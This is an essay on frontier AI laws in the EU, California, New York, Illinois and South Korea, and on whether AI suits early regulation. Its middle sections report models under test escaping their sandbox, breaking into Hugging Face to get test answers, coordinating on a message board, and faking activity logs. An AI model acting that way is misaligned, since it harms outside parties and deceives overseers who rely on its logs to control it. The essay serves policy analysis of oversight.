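On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Reporting began in January 2024. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

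The European Union passed a statute, which is harder to undo. The European Commission proposed this law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

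In California, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have made developers work out whether their models could cause mass deaths, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

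Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state overhauled it the next spring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two.

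| Rule | Adopted | Binding from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | January 2024, revoked a year later | Set by the 1950 act |
| EU AI Act | Mid-2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
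| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### What developers have to do

SB 53 deserves the closest look because it is the model for the other two state laws. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, a line that few public models were thought to have crossed by May 2026. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must:

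1. Publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.
3. Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.
4. Report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
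5. Give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, without retaliation.

As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard of safety, so a company can be punished for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one.

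Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and only large developers face them. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of its annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* went further by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits test companies against their own standards, so they share SB 53's main weakness.

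California's legislators had considered audits too. They added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. Its strictest duties start at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers dangerous. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

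### Telling the state and being stopped

Requiring a company to disclose a danger is very different from giving a regulator the power to stop it. In the 1950s, an electricity company could not load fuel into a reactor until the Atomic Energy Commission had approved it. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its safety report and release the model on the same day, and no official has to read the report first.

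Earlier versions of the state laws were stricter. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature first passed it, but the state's overhaul of the act removed the ban. CSIS finds that across the states, the most burdensome proposals failed and the ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

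From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but a developer meets the condition by filing the statement and paying a fee, and the state does not have to agree that the model is safe.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and then restrict its sale or order the developer to withdraw it. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on the market for some time before the Commission acted.

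The American government considered requiring approval before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on developers. The order issued in June instead lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model before release. By then five developers had agreed to let the government test their models in this way.

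But on 12 June, the government used its existing authority over exports to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The strongest power over the new technology came from a law written for other purposes, as with the quarantine law that NASA encountered in 1965.

### A law that is supposed to produce evidence

The case for requiring only disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. This is nearly the same as Collingridge's dilemma. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Officials can then check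 their claims and use what they learn to write later rules.

The law also provides for its own revision, like the recombinant DNA guidelines and the Montreal Protocol. Every year from January 2027, one state department must recommend whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and another must summarise the incidents it has reviewed.

Some people who usually dislike regulation also support this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey 2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report is less detached than Bailey's, since one of its authors now works for the state office that receives the incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

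The approach depends on the evidence arriving, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. The state has no inspectors to send into a laboratory. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public will see even less than the state does. CalMatters (2025) reported that the incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The annual summaries will be anonymous.

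### When models left their tests

SB 53 faced its first serious test about six months after it took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems, taking more than 17,000 actions within hours. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally prevent them from attacking anyone. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI realized that its own experiment was the source.

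In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working without supervision, had found a message board where they left each other notes, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI let the investigators study only an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

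Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems without permission. Reuters then connected OpenAI to an earlier incident in which agents took over a German website in May.

No one is known to have been physically hurt in any of these incidents, and anyone worried about a catastrophe would see them as near misses. But Hugging Face was actually harmed, since its credentials were stolen and its systems entered.

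### Why California received no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What the law covers | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury | No |
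| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

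The first three are fairly clear. The fourth does not require any injury, but it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test. That reading is open to question, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, while the fourth category covers deceiving the developer. Faking activity logs looks quite like that kind of deception, a detail the investigators published about two weeks after Snow spoke. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since that phrase can be interpreted in many ways.

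The state might have learned something from the confidential summaries of internal risks, but these cover only assessments a company has chosen to make. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The law was meant to produce evidence, but it did not require a report of the most informative incident of its first year. The public learned about the incident from the victim, and then from a company that chose to admit to it. This serious failure seems to be one of drafting. The law requires a public safety report only when a company releases a model, and most types of reportable incident must involve an injury. The intrusion came from a test and injured nobody. Britain's embryo law of 1990 had a similar problem, because its drafters foresaw cloning but described the wrong technique.

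Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. He is probably right that the intrusion would have had to be reported. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, though some of its supporters suggest it would have. Its yearly audits were not due to start until January 2026, and an auditor might easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI itself didn't know about.

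### Early for which harm?

The warning dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people might be unable to interfere with a machine that was pursuing the wrong purpose. In May 2023, five months before Biden's order, hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

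Harm to users also came before the laws. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida also killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company, Character.AI. California responded with an ordinary late rule. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that he had signed further bills on chatbots by mid-September 2026. It would be unfair to call SB 53 late because of these deaths, since legislators wrote it to prevent other harms.

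| What counts as the harm | First known case | EU duties | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's death after long conversations with a chatbot | 2023 | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| A model under test enters an outside system on its own | May 2026 | Early | Early | Early on paper only | Late |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | None | Early | Early | Early so far, on paper | Early so far, on paper |

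In the middle row, the EU's duties were in force before the intrusions, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Illinois counts as late by date, but the intrusions cannot have prompted its bill, because the legislature sent it to the governor on 26 June, before the public had heard about any of these incidents. Biden's order would have been early in the last two rows if it had stayed in force.

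The last row is the fairest test because it is close to the harm described in the American laws. Two of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53 were already demonstrated hazards without AI. Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people, and a single cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The third route, a model that evades its developer's control, has never injured anyone. The law therefore came before any harm only for loss of control. For chemical weapons and cyberattacks, it followed a demonstrated hazard, as reactor licensing did.

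These early laws have placed little burden on developers. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies had promised to do so. The law turned those promises into obligations, which matters if a company later wants to abandon them. There is no public sign that the law has made any developer delay or cancel a model.

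### What followed the intrusions

The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden and revealed that a larger harm was possible. Some positions changed quickly as a result. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. But Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said that regulation should be federal.

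Senators were by then discussing a federal law, which would come after a near miss if Congress passed it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, a much stronger power than any in the state laws, and the company could challenge the decision in court. But by mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

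The draft would also pre-empt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Pre-emption has been the main political dispute over the state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states that passed burdensome ones. States have nevertheless passed more AI laws (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

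According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three state laws let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. OpenAI hopes matching state laws will become a national standard without Congress, an idea it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A federal law that pre-empted the state laws could make the rules much stronger if it included a power to block releases, but it could also replace early rules already in force with very little.

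The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. It could use them to examine the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies may have a defence. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

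## Which of the conditions does advanced AI share?

Advanced AI only partly meets most of the conditions for an early rule. Well-placed experts have given frightening warnings, and a few companies lead the field. But anyone can download models that are only months behind the best, the most obvious point of control is weakening, and there is no general substitute for a more capable model.

### What the warnings describe

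In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a letter asking developers to pause their largest experiments. The statement on extinction followed two months later. More recently, people who run the leading companies have also called for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors.

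Like Paul Berg in the 1970s, these people could stop their own work. Berg postponed his own experiment before asking others to pause, whereas the AI companies have mostly kept going. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) notes that many signatories of the 2023 letter promptly ignored it.

Vermeer also found the warnings about AI less concrete than those about nuclear war. Planners could describe how many weapons two countries would fire and what would follow, but scenarios for an AI catastrophe lacked that detail. This is no longer true of cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The developers of the Firefox browser publish corrected code before the update reaches users. The model used these corrections to produce working attacks on six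 releases, with each attack needing only one click from the victim. Together with that summer's intrusions, this test makes an AI cyberattack easy to picture. It is much harder to picture how people would permanently lose control of a model, or what would happen next.

Brookhaven's 1957 study, WASH-740, estimated the damage from a reactor accident but could not calculate its probability. Tests of AI models measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, but don't estimate how many people would be hurt or how likely anyone is to try. Legislators chose the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in California's SB 53 as thresholds, not forecasts. Other researchers can repeat these tests of AI models, however, which they could not have done with a reactor disaster near a city.

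Many developers have promised precautions that begin only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Those promises depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has judged that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Tests have made some of the danger concrete, but AI still has no equivalent of WASH-740's damage figures.

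Experts also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Vermeer writes that genetic engineers broadly agreed their work carried meaningful risks, even when they disagreed about what to do, and that AI researchers have no similar consensus. This is probably a smaller obstacle to national rules than it seems, since NASA accepted a quarantine even though most scientists thought the Moon was sterile. It matters more for treaties, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to give anything up.

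### A few leaders and many copies

A handful of companies make the best models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares five leading models from October 2026 by their scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic made two of them, and OpenAI, Google and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI made one each. Moonshot's model came second, with 55 points against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

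Moonshot then released the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. Companies have commercial reasons to release weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for an earlier Moonshot model overwhelmed the company's computers within three days. Releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines and help it compete with American rivals.

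Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on another Artificial Analysis index, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the lag over the whole year on its own index, and in October 2026 it published a separate estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

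| Comparison | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer estimates are probably better guides to danger, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Laboratories also have private models that none of these comparisons include. But even eight months is little time for a legislature to act. SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, and that followed more than a year of argument about its predecessor.

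A developer can take precautions before releasing weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it. But someone who has the weights may be able to train that ability back in, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. Few actors therefore have a dangerous ability when it first appears, and many more have it within a year.

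The leading companies are also in two rival countries. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentions it. The talks are a better start than open hostility, but neither country has given anything up.

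Attempts at restraint can make a rivalry worse. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals began holding papers back. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the weapons seriously.

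### Chips and the 10^26 line

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so computing power is the obvious thing to control, and the United States already restricts exports of the best chips. Vermeer points out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on physical things such as fissionable material, because secrets leaked and no one could take them back. In AI, chips are the nearest equivalent to fissionable material, while model weights and training methods are more like the secrets.

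According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies only to models above that number, so a model just below it needs no safety report, however capable it is.

The disclosure prompted a debate on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user noted that Anthropic's figure covers all stages of training. SB 53 also counts every stage, so the two numbers can be compared directly. The user thought the figure was very bad news for proposed treaties that would verify restraint by monitoring large data centres, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train advanced models.

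Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and the relevant figure is the amount of computing the dangerous abilities need. If even one model exceeded the 10^26 threshold, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, but the company must provide safety reports only for the models above that threshold.

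A threshold like this loses its reach as training methods improve. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today, and methods become three times as efficient every year. After t years, the same ability takes

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3^t

operations. It reaches the American line after one year. After three years it takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, close to the European Union's line of 10^25. The starting figure and the first threefold gain are similar to ones Nesov supposes for Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic knows the real numbers.

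Critics had predicted this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, explains that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had projected that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A model could therefore have exceeded the computing threshold but been exempt because it cost too little to train. An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected.

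#### What could replace the line?

Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. But developers then improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and the original loss figure does not reflect that. Radar Digital gives these examples, with scores from an index Anthropic uses internally:

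| Models | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own dangers. Anthropic would rather judge finished models by what they can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and would also consider how much of the work on new models AI does. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but they again depend on unreliable tests.

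In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company account for all its computing and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when developers slow down, and serving customers takes 51%. A developer cannot escape this kind of limit by training a model efficiently enough to keep a single training run under a threshold. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could cheat their basic method, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

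Computing power is still a useful way to control a large company, which needs it to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But it has become a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, and it gives officials little control over a model already on other people's computers.

### What precautions cost a developer

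Testing and disclosure seem to be a small burden on large developers compared with delay. The leading companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic has gone further than the state laws and plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams have.

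Delaying a release is more expensive, but OpenAI accepted some delay in 2026. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

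Going by those dates, OpenAI held back its best new product for a month or two, while it still had other models to sell. The episode shows that a company in a close race will sometimes delay a product as a precaution. It also put the burden of proof on the developer, which no American law does. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have changed its mind. A short delay is also weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

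A long pause would cost much more, and the first company to stop would lose customers to the others. That is why Pachocki and Amodei want developers to act together, as biologists did in 1974. But the biologists put off only two types of experiment for a few months, a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product customers already pay for.

A country that restricts only its own companies has the same problem. Vermeer gives the example of encryption, whose export the United States restricted until around the end of the 1990s. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, while determined users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway. The policy also encouraged designers to build in weak "export-grade" options, which caused security problems for decades, including some that researchers found in 2023.

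### A substitute for old encryption

CFC makers could sell another chemical that cooled refrigerators just as well. AI has no general substitute of this kind, because the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help a criminal exploit it. Developers can remove some abilities, as Moonshot tried to do, but customers may want those abilities for legitimate work.

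Although AI has no substitute, the thing it puts at risk sometimes does. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

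The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, which cryptographers had already designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. The danger now depends largely on how fast everyone else can switch. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third may well find them too, and if open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, secrecy will not help for long.

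This is about as favourable as the conditions get. The warning was specific, two companies controlled the knowledge, and a replacement was ready, but only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different danger. Most other targets are harder to replace. If a model helped someone design a new disease, for example, nobody could replace people's immune systems.

### Which technology is AI most like?

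Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies. The first four columns below follow his assessment, and the last applies the same tests to AI as of December 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though experts disagree how serious |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
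| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less over time | No | No | At the frontier, but much less so for users of open weights |
| Physical things officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not copied weights |

He thinks an international agency like the one for nuclear energy could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical resources that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the biologists' approach, in which trusted public bodies help researchers agree on rules. The leading closed models are closer to the first kind, and open-weight models are moving towards the second. He marks genetic engineering "No" for military uses, which is hard to defend as a description of the field given the Soviet weapons programme, though he deliberately treats biological weapons as a separate subject.

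The essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares AI with nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph (lie detector). It concludes that experts should never police themselves alone. Cambridge, for example, added its own biohazards committee and laboratory inspections to the federal guidelines on recombinant DNA, and still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The polygraph had no such oversight. Courts began rejecting its results in the 1920s, but other users adopted it without proof that it worked. By 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

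No earlier technology combined AI's generality, ease of copying and ability to act without instructions at each step. Some people think AI is too different for such comparisons to be of much use, and Vermeer half agrees, concluding that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them". The differences are a good reason to distrust any plan that treats AI as a new kind of reactor, but a weaker objection to checking conditions one at a time, since chips can be like uranium in one respect even if models are not like bombs. Because of these differences, though, meeting a condition may help less than it did for earlier technologies.

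#### Would it be wiser to wait?

Lindsey draws a more cautious lesson from history, that regulators who act too harshly and too early "may end up doing more damage than the technology itself would have". The main example is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in some places, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a flag. Parliament kept the main restrictions until 1896. By then they also applied to light motor cars, and critics blamed them for letting France, Germany and the United States take the lead in making cars. Lindsey does not try to prove the critics right.

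The Red Flag Act is a weaker example of an early rule than it looks, because it followed fatal accidents, which members of Parliament described in the 1865 debate. The engines they had in mind weighed up to 14 tons, and some restriction on them was reasonable. The law did harm because Parliament failed to revise it when vehicles changed. Even with more evidence, nobody in 1865 could have known what a motor car would be like in 1895.

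The case for waiting is stronger for technical details than for rules that collect information. By 2026, a threshold written in 2023 already failed to cover record-setting models, and officials who had waited might have chosen a better measure. But waiting does not produce evidence unless somebody has to report it. A technology can also become too common to restrict easily while people are still arguing about whether it works, as happened with the polygraph.

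| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid expert warning | Met for cyberattacks, partly met for loss of control | Tests and intrusions have made the first concrete, but the second is still hard to picture |
| Broad expert agreement | Unmet | AI researchers disagree about how serious the danger is |
| Few actors | Partly met | A few companies lead, but open-weight models follow within months |
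| Agreement between the main rival states | Mostly unmet | Trump and Xi have discussed principles without binding limits |
| Point of control | Partly met | Large companies need chips, but capable models can fall below the 10^26 line and copied weights are out of reach |
| Developer must show safety before release | Unmet in American law | OpenAI held back a model under its own standards |
| Cheap precaution | Met for testing and disclosure, unmet for a long pause | Delay is costly unless rivals stop too |
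| Available substitute | Unmet, with narrow exceptions | Newer encryption standards were ready, but most other targets have no replacement |
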